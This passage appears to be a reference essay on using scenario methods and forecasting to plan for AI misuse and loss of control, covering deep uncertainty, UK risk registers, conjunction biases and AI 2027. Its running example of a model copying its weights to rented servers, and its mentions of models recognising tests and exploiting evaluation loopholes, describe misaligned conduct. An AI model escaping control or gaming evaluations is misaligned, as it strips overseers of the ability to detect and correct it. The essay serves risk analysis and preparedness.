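# Scenario methods for assessing AI misuse and loss-of-control risks under deep uncertainty

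## Misuse, loss of control and deep uncertainty

Scenario methods are used to examine a decision by working through several possible futures instead of only the most likely one. Military planners and oil companies developed them in the second half of the twentieth century, and governments now use them for pandemics, floods, energy supply and war. More recently, researchers and officials have applied them to artificial intelligence, chiefly to the dangers that people will use AI systems to do serious harm and that humans will lose control of AI systems. The record is too short to estimate how often either danger occurs, and nobody can safely run the worst cases as experiments.

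### Two kinds of harm

Misuse is harm that a person or group causes on purpose with the help of an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls this malicious use and includes fraud and other crime, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. At the less severe end, scams and fake intimate images made with AI are well documented, though there is little systematic data on how common they are. The risks at the most severe end are mostly conjecture, but some test results are worrying. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would give novices real help with biological weapons.

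In the same report, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. They class it with malfunctions, alongside unreliability, which fits because it can happen without anyone intending it. Both conditions must hold, so if an AI agent oversteps its instructions but stops when an engineer cuts its access, it has misbehaved, but its operators have not lost control in this sense.

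Two short cases will serve as running examples.

- **The water attack.** A criminal group with modest technical skill uses a commercial AI model to break into the systems of a regional water company. Several hundred thousand households lose their supply.
- **The escaped model.** An AI developer's unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud servers and keeps running there after the developer has shut down the original.

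The escaped-model scenario comes from *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to ask governments who would detect the copy, which agency would be responsible, and what legal power would let that agency order the servers shut down. Whether the case amounts to loss of control depends on the answers. It would not count as loss of control if the cloud company found the account and closed it the same afternoon.

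Misuse and loss of control can also occur in the same event. An employee might deliberately copy the model out, set it running and then find that he cannot stop it either. Misuse has then become loss of control, and a plan that assigns misuse to the police and loss of control to a technical agency will have to specify who takes charge during the transition.

### What makes the uncertainty deep

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk, where people can measure the chances, and uncertainty, where they cannot. A life insurer does not know which customers will die this year but can estimate quite well how many will. A founder who opens the first business of its kind has no past cases from which to estimate its chances of success.

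One ordinary kind of uncertainty comes only from missing data. For example, nobody knows at first the odds of drawing a red ball from an urn with an unknown mix of red and white balls. But everyone agrees on how the urn works, and after a few hundred draws they will reach nearly the same estimate.

Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely the outcomes are. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, did much to popularize the term. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), their book, also included disagreement about how to value the outcomes. The parties dispute which outcomes are possible, whether someone is changing the probabilities over time, and whether the situation can be modelled as random draws at all.

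A short record without an AI disaster cannot, on its own, show that the annual probability of one is very low. Suppose a disaster has the same unknown probability *p* every year, independently of other years, and *n* years pass without one. The chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would make this chance less than 5 per cent. For a long record, that rules out values above roughly 3/*n*. Establishing in this way that the annual probability is below 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 years without a disaster. Five such years would rule out only values above about 45 per cent.

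Nuclear engineers have no 300,000-year record either, but they can estimate a reactor's risk by multiplying the known failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, using a shared model of how those failures combine. For AI, the model itself is in dispute. The calculation above also assumed a constant *p*, which is hard to believe of systems that change every few months, so a clean record from last year's systems is weak evidence about next year's. Bengio and colleagues report that by February 2026 AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They find it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically.

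Misuse differs from natural hazards such as floods because attackers learn and adapt. A criminal group will look for whatever a water company has left undefended, so statistics of past attacks partly reflect past defences. Loss of control poses a similar problem, even without malice, because testing a model may change the behaviour being measured. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

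There are few precedents. The 2026 incidents, in which AI agents broke out of the bounds of their tests, are precedents for the first steps of an escaped-model scenario, but they provide little evidence of how it would end if nobody could stop the model.

Experts also disagree about both the timing of advanced AI and how it would cause harm. Mengesha and colleagues point to timelines that differ by orders of magnitude. Some researchers picture loss of control as a sudden escape by a capable system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slow handover in which people give up one function after another to AI until they have lost their influence. A government that expects a sudden escape will want the power to switch off servers, but that power is of little use against a gradual handover, where no single server is the problem. On misuse, specialists dispute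 whether a lack of information or a lack of hands-on skill holds back would-be attackers, and an AI system relieves those two shortages to very different degrees.

People can state probabilities even under deep uncertainty. In Bayesian decision theory, probabilities express degrees of belief, and one can have a degree of belief about anything. Experts do supply numbers when asked. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Alexander Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in a Delphi study, in which participants answer over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. For 18 of 24 AI risk domains, the experts gave at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic harm within five years if things carried on as they were. However, harm could count as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion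 dollars in losses, and the second threshold is far easier to reach than the first. Nor can anyone yet check these judgements against a run of outcomes. The parties to a decision therefore lack common ground for preferring one probability to another, and a decision that depends on which one is used will look arbitrary to anyone who holds a different one.

### Predict, then act, or monitor and adapt

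Officials usually predict and then act. They list the risks, estimate the likelihood and impact of each, rank them, and prepare for those at the top. Mengesha and colleagues argue that most government preparation for AI follows this pattern. The procedure works well when the estimates are reasonably accurate. But if one respected group puts the annual likelihood of a disaster at 2 per cent and another at 1 in 100,000, the expected harm differs by a factor of 2,000 and the risk could rank almost anywhere.

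The alternative, monitor and adapt, starts from the measures. Planners look for steps that would help across many futures, take the cheap ones now, and agree in advance on signposts, which are observable developments that will prompt a review of the plan. Mengesha and colleagues trace the approach through US defence planning and Dutch flood protection; robust decision making is one detailed version of it. For the escaped model, a government might name a lead agency today, settle how that agency reaches the cloud companies at night, and agree to reconsider emergency powers if a test produces a certain result. It could take these steps without estimating when the escape would happen or how likely it is.

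AI developers have adopted an approach partway between the two. Under "if-then commitments", a company names a dangerous capability in advance and states what safeguards it will apply once a model shows it. The company doesn't have to predict when that will happen, but it must detect the capability when it appears, so the approach depends heavily on the same tests that models are learning to recognise.

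Supporters of the second approach most often cite Britain's experience with COVID-19. An influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the preparations did not account for spread by people without symptoms, a defining feature of COVID-19. The ranking was right, since a pandemic did come and was as serious as its ranking implied. The mistake was to build the plan around one particular disease. A government could therefore improve its AI forecasts considerably and still prepare for the wrong scenario.

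Monitoring is limited by how much warning it can give. *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a UK House of Lords committee report published in December 2021, gives the example of a severe solar storm. Britain would have perhaps 12 hours' notice of the storm, but only 15 to 30 minutes' notice of how severe its effects would be. That is too little time to build a response. If an AI crisis moved as fast, the government could adapt only with what it had prepared beforehand.

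### What a likelihood threshold leaves out

The British system also shows how novel risks can be left out when officials must estimate a likelihood before they can plan. The UK government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) and publishes an external version, most recently the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), released on 14 July 2026. Mengesha and colleagues write that the NSRA excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Both figures have an official source, but one is now partly out of date and the other is hard to confirm as current.

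The source is a method document, apparently from the 2019 round, that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published in evidence. To be included, a risk needed a credible possibility of occurring in the next two years, which generally meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 probability in the next year. (Elsewhere the document mistakenly converts this to 0.00001 per cent instead of 0.001 per cent.) An attack could also qualify if there was credible evidence that perpetrators had the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country was vulnerable. Officials could also set a risk aside for review if they had too little evidence to assess it.

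The horizon has since changed. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials assess non-malicious risks over five years and malicious ones over two, because malicious threats change faster. The 2023 register introduced the longer period, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, welcomed at the time. The guide's explanation of the method mentions no floor, and its lowest likelihood band covers everything under 0.2 per cent. Officials may still apply a floor when they decide what enters the classified assessment, but the guide neither confirms nor withdraws the old figure.

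The water attack easily qualifies for the register under these rules. It has perpetrators, so under the older method officials could include it based on intent, capability and vulnerability, without estimating a probability. The 2026 register contains a new entry for a cyberattack on water infrastructure, and the guide notes that AI can make such attacks faster and allow less skilled people to carry them out. The escaped model is harder to include. It has no perpetrator in the ordinary sense, so officials would have to estimate its probability, which requires a kind of evidence that isn't available for an unprecedented event.

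The main obstacle is probably the demand for evidence, together with the permission to set aside risks that lack it, rather than the likelihood floor, whatever its current status. For most domains, the experts in the Delphi study gave a chance of at least 10 per cent over five years. That is roughly 2 per cent a year, some two thousand times the old threshold, so anyone who accepts those judgements as evidence must include the risks. Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, made much the same complaint to the Lords committee, saying that Britain was likely to be poorly prepared for risks whose likelihood is difficult to estimate. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reports a separate criticism that the NSRA neglected risks that emerge over a longer period.

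The government assesses AI as a chronic risk, not an acute one. Acute risks are discrete events that call for an emergency response, while chronic risks wear away at the economy, security or way of life over years. The *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published by the Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science in July 2025, uses a separate method and runs parallel to the register, which remains the principal assessment of acute risks. This arrangement suits a gradual loss of human influence fairly well, but it suits the escaped model badly, because a model escaping to someone else's servers is a discrete event. Departments must now show how chronic risks worsen acute events, which narrows the gap, but each entry in the register must still be based on an acute event.

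In fairness to the register, its makers never meant it to list everything, and a government that planned for every conceivable disaster would plan badly for all of them. They also prepare for consequences that many risks share. Tankers and bottled water, for example, are as useful after a burst main as after a cyberattack. Such preparation covers a large part of the water attack but much less of the escaped model, because planning for floods or heatwaves would not have led anyone to acquire the power to trace and shut down rented servers.

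### Scenarios and their neighbours

A scenario is a structured description of one possible course of events or state of the world, used to examine decisions. It does not need a probability, which is why scenarios appeal to people who have to plan for an AI model escaping control but cannot show that this is likely enough to meet a likelihood threshold.

A world scenario describes general conditions at a future date, such as how capable and widespread AI is, who owns it and how far governments cooperate. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes five such worlds. A threat scenario traces one route from a starting condition to a specific harm. The water attack becomes a threat scenario once someone specifies how the group gets access to the model, at which points the company or the model's developer might have noticed, and how long the water is off. The two kinds are used together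 because the right response to a threat depends on the world in which it occurs. If three companies own nearly all the computers that can run an advanced model, the escaped model can run in few places and the government can contact those three companies. If suitable machines can be rented everywhere, the government needs a different plan.

People also often use "scenario" for a third activity, the role-playing exercise. Participants take the parts of, say, a minister, a regulator and a cloud company, receive news in instalments and decide what to do. The organisers write the opening scenario, but the players' decisions shape what follows, sometimes in ways the organisers had not planned. The exercise produces a record of what the players chose and where they got stuck.

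The scenario method developed at RAND in the 1950s, where the strategist Herman Kahn wrote out sequences of events that might lead to nuclear war. Like AI planners now, he was studying something that had never happened and that nobody could stage as a test. Kahn took the word "scenario" from film and theatre, and he used scenarios to make officers and officials think through consequences they preferred to leave vague. Companies took up the method in the 1960s. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and his colleagues at Royal Dutch Shell gave managers a set of futures that included a sharp rise in the oil price. According to the story that made scenario planning famous, this left Shell readier than its rivals when the price jumped in 1973. Much of that story comes from Wack and others at Shell, and a single success would not prove that the method works in any case. Wack himself put less emphasis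 on having foreseen the shock than on having changed how managers saw their business.

Three other tools are easily confused with scenarios. A threat model, a term from computer security, describes who or what might cause harm, by what means, and through which weaknesses. It is more general than a threat scenario. The water company's threat model might list criminals, hostile states and careless contractors, along with every weakness each could use, while a threat scenario describes one of them using one weakness on a particular night. AI researchers also use threat models for loss of control, where the AI system itself is the source of danger.

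The reasonable worst case is in effect a threat scenario used to compare risks. British officials write one for each risk in the register, and the guide defines it as the worst plausible version of the risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. The Lords committee called it a subjective judgement, somewhere between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one, and a planning tool rather than a prediction. Because every department sets its case at a similar level of severity, officials can compare a flood with a terrorist attack without comparing the mildest version of one with the harshest version of the other. They then estimate the likelihood of each case. The 2026 pandemic case, for example, assumes that up to half the population falls ill and has an estimated likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent. One case per risk is enough for ranking but provides only a limited test of a plan, which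 can cope with the chosen version and fail in a milder one that unfolds differently.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how probable it is, that can be scored against the outcome. An example is "There is a 3 per cent chance that a cyberattack will cut off water to 100,000 British households before the end of 2028" (the figure is invented). In January 2029 anyone can check whether the attack happened, and with enough such forecasts from one person can work out how well calibrated that person is. A scenario describing the same attack cannot be scored this way, because whether the attack happens does not determine whether the scenario succeeded or failed.

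## Why a scenario is not a prediction

A scenario becomes a forecast when someone claims that events will unfold that way. Most scenario planners don't make that claim, partly because each uncertain detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true as written. Yet readers tend to find a more detailed story more convincing.

### The arithmetic of a long story

A story comes true only if all its steps do. To get its probability, one multiplies the chance of the first step by the chance of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

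P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₙ given all the earlier steps)

Each added step multiplies a scenario's probability by a number no greater than 1, so it makes the scenario less likely unless the step is certain. Suppose the escaped-model story has ten steps, such as obtaining a password, copying the model's files out and renting a server, and each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before. The whole story then has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. For the story to have an even chance, each step would have to be about 93 per cent likely.

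A scenario's probability depends on how likely each step is given the steps before it. Critics sometimes multiply the steps' separate probabilities instead, which is a mistake if the steps share a cause. For example, a model that can get out of its developer's network can probably also rent a server. If we know only that each of ten steps is 80 per cent likely on its own, the chance of all ten could be anything from zero to 80 per cent.

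A low probability for one scenario also doesn't mean a low probability for the harm it describes. A model might escape through a stolen password, a careless contractor or a flaw in the test environment. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 2 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 18 per cent. A scenario about one of those routes probably won't happen, but it is still useful because a government that prepares for one route gets much of what it needs for the other nine. The conjunction argument is therefore a reason not to treat a scenario as a prediction, but it doesn't weaken the reasons for studying it.

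### Why detail persuades

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether professionals respect this arithmetic in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In July 1982 they put questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations in the same year. Every future that contains both events contains the suspension, so the pair cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. But the mean estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high. (These are geometric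 means, which a few very high answers distort less than they would an ordinary average.)

The forecasters made the same error about oil. They gave a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22 per cent, but gave the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in prices a probability of 0.36 per cent. In a separate study, students thought it more likely that a California earthquake would cause a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people than that such a flood would happen anywhere in North America from any cause.

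The causal link seems to account for much of the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58 per cent thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When they asked about a heart attack in one man and the age of another, unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29 per cent. They suggest that people start with how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and adjust too little from there. On this account, people overestimate the probability of both an invasion of Poland and a diplomatic break because the invasion would have made the break quite likely. Scenarios consist largely of such causal links, and good scenario writers work hard on them.

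The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that many biases of this kind disappear when the experimenter asks about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support Gigerenzer. In a version of the heart-attack question that asked for percentages, 65 per cent of students made the error. The share was 25 per cent when students estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, and 11 per cent when they also had to estimate the number of men over 55 first. This remedy is harder to use on events that happen at most once, because there is no set of cases to count. But a planner can still use part of it, by asking experts for the chance that a model escapes by any route before asking for the chance that it escapes by the route in the scenario.

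It is also unlikely that people made this error because they read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one of the two statements, so neither group had anything to contrast it with.

The experiment shows that the two groups' answers were inconsistent, but not which group was wrong. Perhaps the forecasters who read only about the suspension didn't think of an invasion, so their estimate of 0.14 per cent was too low and the extra detail reminded the others of a real danger. Similarly, Tversky and Kahneman think the gap was smaller on the oil question because a large fall in consumption already brings a price rise to mind. A scenario can probably both alert people to a route they had neglected and then lead them to overrate its likelihood.

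Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on probabilities, but highly misleading as the main way of estimating them. They also warn that scenarios lead people to overrate outcomes reached by a series of likely steps relative to outcomes that can come about in many separately unlikely ways. In AI policy, this bias can encourage complacency, because a developer's plan for releasing a model safely reads as a sequence of likely steps, while the ways it could fail are many and each seem improbable.

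### More futures and more than 100 per cent

Consultants have sold scenario exercises on roughly the promise that working through several stories corrects for how a single story can mislead. Econlib (2006) describes an industry that claims to reduce overconfidence by making business people imagine why they might be wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the idea in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his book on a twenty-year study of political forecasting.

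Tetlock compared specialists with "dilettantes", educated professionals judging matters outside their own field. He also sorted people by how they thought into hedgehogs, who explain most things through one big idea, and foxes, who use many ideas and readily criticise their own. Foxes were the better forecasters in the study as a whole. For the scenario exercises, he had people work through different ways a situation might develop, such as how Canada might hold together or break up over Quebec, and give probabilities for them.

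According to Steve LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, imagining a future made it seem more likely. When Tetlock asked people about the separate ways an outcome could happen, their probabilities for those ways could add up to more than their probability for the outcome itself. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures could add up to well over 100 per cent, and more detail made this worse. The effect was stronger for specialists than for dilettantes, for foxes than for hedgehogs, and for futures that involved change than for those in which things stayed much the same.

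Rescaling the numbers afterwards isn't enough, as an invented example shows. An official gives a 20 per cent chance that some AI model will escape its developer's control within five years, and 80 per cent that none will. She then spends a day studying four distinct routes to an escape and gives each 15 per cent, but still thinks 80 per cent is about right for no escape. Her total is now 140 per cent. If she divides everything by 1.4, the numbers add up to 100 per cent, but the chance of an escape has risen from 20 to about 43 per cent. She may have learned something that justifies part of the rise, but most of it could equally come from counting the same danger four times.

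LeCompte reports that when Tetlock's hedgehogs were shown their inconsistent sums, they tended to go back to the probabilities they had given before the exercise. Foxes tended to move towards the relative probabilities they had formed during it, as the official did. Limited evidence suggested that the exercises made forecasts less accurate, especially those of foxes.

These findings are worrying for AI scenario workshops, which tend to invite knowledgeable, open-minded people and ask them to imagine rapid change. Tetlock studied politics, and the evidence on accuracy is too thin to conclude that every workshop makes its participants worse forecasters. But an organiser who wants probabilities would do well to collect them before the scenario exercise starts. Scenario exercises may still improve decisions, which researchers have studied separately. One clear benefit in Tetlock's work was that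 participants remembered their own earlier forecasts more accurately when they worked through what else might have happened in the past.

Planners who refuse to give probabilities have a reason besides modesty. Writing a scenario may impair the judgement of the people who would have to estimate its probability.

### *AI 2027*, a story offered as a forecast

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, is the best-known AI scenario, and it does state predictive accuracy as its goal. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI systems to speed up its own AI research, with each generation helping to build the next. During 2027 the systems go from being able to do most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at every task. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which AI takes over, and a more hopeful "slowdown"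 ending.

AI 2027 was written one period at a time until the story reached an ending, then scrapped and written again. It draws on about 25 tabletop (role-playing) exercises and on feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and in technical work. For 2025 and 2026, it relies heavily on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the plot depends on AI accelerating AI research, which AI 2027 treats as much less predictable. It considers it plausible that the progress shown in that year would happen up to about five times faster or slower, so it might take as little as ten weeks or as long as five years.

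The title of AI 2027 misled some people about when its authors expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. At publication, 2027 was their modal year for AGI, which is the single most likely year but can still be quite unlikely. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, and spreads the other 50 per cent thinly over later years or never. The mode is 2027, but there is an 80 per cent chance that AGI doesn't arrive that year, and the median falls at the end of 2029. The authors' own medians were somewhat later than 2027, and they added a note saying so in November 2025.

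Around that time, Kokotajlo moved his estimate to about 2030, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They think the difference between 2027 and 2030 has limited operational consequence. This is hard to reconcile with their warning that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time on the shortest timelines, because three more years would be enough to complete some of them.

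Early in 2026 the authors' organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded the story's predictions for 2025. It found that the quantities it could measure had progressed at roughly two-thirds of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on track. If that pace held, an event the story placed 24 months after publication would happen after about 36.

This is a respectable result for such a detailed forecast, though its authors graded it themselves. It supports the later parts of the story much less than it might appear to. In the earlier example of a ten-step story, each step is 80 per cent likely given the ones before. After three steps have happened, the chance of the whole story rises from 11 per cent to 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent. It has almost doubled only because fewer steps remain, and each of the other seven is as doubtful as it was before.

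Early evidence should raise confidence in those steps only if this story gave that evidence a higher probability than its rivals did. The two endings of *AI 2027* share the same events until the plot divides, so checking its predictions for 2025 cannot favour either ending, although humans lose control in one and keep it in the other. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a world in which AI keeps improving but takes decades to transform the economy. Better coding assistants in 2025 are consistent with that world too. Measuring the pace of progress can show that a trend line was too steep, but it reveals little about whether automated research will accelerate itself, what goals the resulting systems will have, or how governments will respond.

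If AI developed more slowly than a scenario assumes, governments would have longer to legislate, competitors longer to catch up and researchers longer to find out whether their safety methods work. Each of these could change which events happen, as well as when.

Critics have attacked both the scenario's plot and the model behind its dates. Sceptics contend, as Sarma and colleagues put it, that a series of individually plausible steps can make an implausible whole. Defenders answer that the scenario forces critics to identify which steps they reject. That is a fair demand of someone who calls the scenario impossible, but someone who calls it improbable can consider every step 80 per cent likely and still be right. In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a physicist, argued that the timeline model published alongside the scenario assumed faster-than-exponential growth on weak evidence, and that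 this assumption largely determined the result. Its developers accepted some of his points and revised the model.

*AI 2027* is also hard to judge if events don't match its story. It presents the story as a best guess but also as "one of many possible futures", and compares the exercise to the US military's gaming out a war over Taiwan, which nobody would mark down because the war didn't happen. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio recommended *AI 2027* on similar grounds, saying that nobody has a crystal ball but that such work can help people notice important questions. People can therefore praise the story as a forecast if it does well and defend it as a scenario if it does badly. To its credit, *AI 2027* makes this harder than most scenarios do by giving numbers and dates that others can check.

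### The case for giving odds

Most scenario writers publish nothing comparable, and the case against them is quite strong. If a government commissions five scenarios without probabilities, one of them will probably resemble what happens, and its writers can point to that one. If none does, they can say they never claimed to predict. The writers never learn whether they consistently imagine too much change or too little, and whoever commissions the next set can't tell good scenario writers from merely entertaining ones.

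Readers will also form their own estimates of probability if a scenario doesn't state one. The experiments suggest that after a vivid account of the water attack, these estimates will often be too high, and a stated figure of 1 per cent might at least correct them. The planners, too, made judgements when they chose this attack over a hundred others. Those are called judgements of plausibility, which is a different standard from probability, but readers can't be relied on to keep the two apart.

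Planners usually have to decide at some point which scenarios to plan for. Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends scenario planning for AI strategy, concedes that a strategy will probably work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that planners must then decide which scenarios are more likely. Some decision theorists deny that this choice always requires agreed probabilities, but planners can't make much progress if they treat every imaginable future alike.

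The argument against relying on numerical forecasts is that bad numbers can be worse than none. Convergence Analysis cites a 2019 tournament on AI progress run by Metaculus, a forecasting website, whose combined predictions did only narrowly better than chance according to one analysis. Another analysis, of a different set of AI questions, found better results. Convergence Analysis also cites a long tournament on existential risks in which specialists and forecasters with excellent records argued about AI for months without their views converging. Forecasts about AGI itself have no track record, because AGI is a single event that, as Sarma and colleagues wrote early in 2026, had not occurred. They cite a study of 95 earlier predictions about AI timelines in which the experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts and past predictions that had failed.

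The probability of a whole ten-step scenario is nearly useless, because it will be low, nobody can estimate it well, and it is a poor guide to the harm. Scenario writers therefore have good reason not to put a number on the whole scenario, but that reason doesn't apply to every step. For example, specialists can give a defensible estimate of how likely a cloud company is to notice within a week that an account is running a stolen model, and they can improve that estimate by running a test.

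### Putting the two together

"A Better Crystal Ball", a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, proposes dividing the work between scenario planners and forecasters. The planners describe several distant futures. They then look for nearer developments that would suggest the world is heading towards one of them rather than the others, and turn these into clusters of questions with clear answers and dates. Forecasters put probabilities on the questions and revise them as news comes in. This gives forecasters questions they might not have thought to ask, and adds the scoring that scenarios lack.

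For the escaped model, planners might ask forecasters whether any AI developer will report by the end of 2027 that a model copied itself to a server outside the company's control. Suppose planners think a yes is 60 per cent likely in a world where developers' safeguards are falling behind and 10 per cent likely in a world where they are keeping up. A yes would multiply the odds of the first world against the second by six. If a yes were equally likely in both worlds, the answer would leave the odds unchanged, however accurately forecasters predicted it.

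It is hard to find questions that resolve soon and still distinguish between the scenarios. Developments over the next year are the easiest to forecast, but competing scenarios tend to agree on them, as the grading of *AI 2027* shows. Forecasters might therefore build an excellent record on questions that are almost no help to a government in working out which future it faces. Clusters of questions help somewhat, because several weak clues can add up to strong evidence if they don't all depend on the same trend.

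The proposal would require each profession to give up an assumption about the future. Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), an interview with Scoblic, criticizes the belief that careful enough modelling can make the future known, as well as scenario planners who talk as if anything could happen. Convergence Analysis describes a similar role for AI scenarios, which help researchers identify the right questions to forecast.

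Sarma and colleagues start from forecasts and reach a similar conclusion. They advise officials to treat forecasts of AGI as "scenario-structuring tools" that help to decide which futures deserve a plan. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and their report recommends handling early AGI in the same way. It rates trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals, and predictions of a specific year as poor ones. It also recommends that officials set signposts, such as AI systems that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, but it advises against letting these trigger a response automatically, because people will dispute what any given milestone means when it arrives.

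The report synthesises other people's work and does not test whether planning in this way leads to better decisions. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did the primary drafting, while the human researchers gave direction, checked facts and revised. They found that the drafts sometimes cited papers that did not exist and overstated how confident sources were, and they checked every citation against the original. They saw no sign that the errors pushed the analysis in one direction, but acknowledge that different models might share blind spots. They also recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. That recommendation does not strictly cover a literature review, but readers may reasonably check the report's judgements about AI companies more carefully, because models made by three of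 those companies drafted it.

Its most useful proposal is probably the conditional forecast. A minister who hears that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening does not learn whether she could change that chance. Suppose instead that forecasters give an escaped model a 6 per cent chance of running undetected for a week if cloud companies need not verify their customers, and a 2 per cent chance if they must (both figures are invented). She then has a reason to consider requiring verification.

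A conditional forecast can still mislead her about cause. Governments may bring in verification mainly when escapes are becoming more likely, and forecasters who expect this could honestly give a higher probability of escape with verification than without it, even if verification helps. To avoid this, the question has to specify that the government adopts the rule for reasons unrelated to the danger. Only one of the two forecasts can ever be scored, because the government will either adopt the rule or not.

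### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can change the event it describes. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. According to Sarma and colleagues, the semiconductor industry adopted it as a planning target, and companies invested to meet it for fear of falling behind competitors. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of rapid AI progress could have the same effect by attracting money and talent to the companies trying to bring it about.

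A warning can prevent the outcome it forecasts. If forecasters give a 20 per cent chance of a model escaping, governments respond by tightening security, and no model escapes, the forecast will look too high to anyone scoring it later, even if the warning prevented an escape. Forecasters can avoid this by making the forecast conditional on policy staying the same, but then it can't be scored once policy changes.

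*AI 2027* aims to be accurate, but also to start a conversation about how to steer towards better futures. Publishing it could make its scenario less likely or more likely. A reader in government might take it as a reason to slow the race between companies and countries, while a reader at an AI company might take it as a reason to go faster. If events in 2027 diverge from the scenario, it will be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong about the technology or whether readers acted on it and changed the outcome.

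## What makes a scenario plausible

Scenario planners who don't claim that their scenarios will come true usually select them for plausibility. A scenario is plausible if it fits existing knowledge and its steps could follow from one another. This standard is harder to apply than it sounds, because people also call a scenario plausible when it merely doesn't contradict itself or when it feels convincing.

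### From conceivable to plausible

A story is logically possible if it contains no contradiction. This is a very weak test, because even a story in which an AI model runs for a year on a laptop with no power source would pass it.

Consistency with established knowledge is a stricter test. It excludes the laptop scenario, and also a water attack in which criminals send commands over the internet to a pumping station with no network connection. But it still allows the bare claim that a model will escape next Tuesday, because established knowledge doesn't rule it out.

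A planner can't do much with a scenario that states only an outcome until someone adds a mechanism, which explains how each step brings about the next. For example, a model might find a password in a file that an engineer asked it to repair, then use the password to copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server. With these steps spelled out, a security engineer can object that the developer's network blocks transfers of that size, which nobody could have done from the outcome alone.

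How credible a scenario feels depends on the audience as much as on the story, and vivid detail can make it feel more credible while making it less likely. A scenario can also feel far-fetched when there is little evidence against it. In 2019 many British officials would have found it far-fetched that the government would order almost the whole population to stay at home, although no known fact excluded it and the mechanism was simple. Officials won't use a scenario they find absurd, which gives planners a reason to explain it better rather than drop it. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) tries to base plausibility on evidence instead of feeling. It counts a scenario as sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable", and it tries out a set of indications of this on scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona.

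### Betz on what we know to be possible

The philosopher Gregor Betz developed an account of consistency with knowledge for climate science, where forecasters often can't justify precise probabilities. On the definition that Betz discussed in 2015, a statement is seriously possible at a given time if it is consistent with the entire body of background knowledge at that time. Often nobody has established whether it is, so he distinguishes three situations:

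- **Verified.** Someone has shown that the hypothesis is consistent with background knowledge. This doesn't show that it is true.
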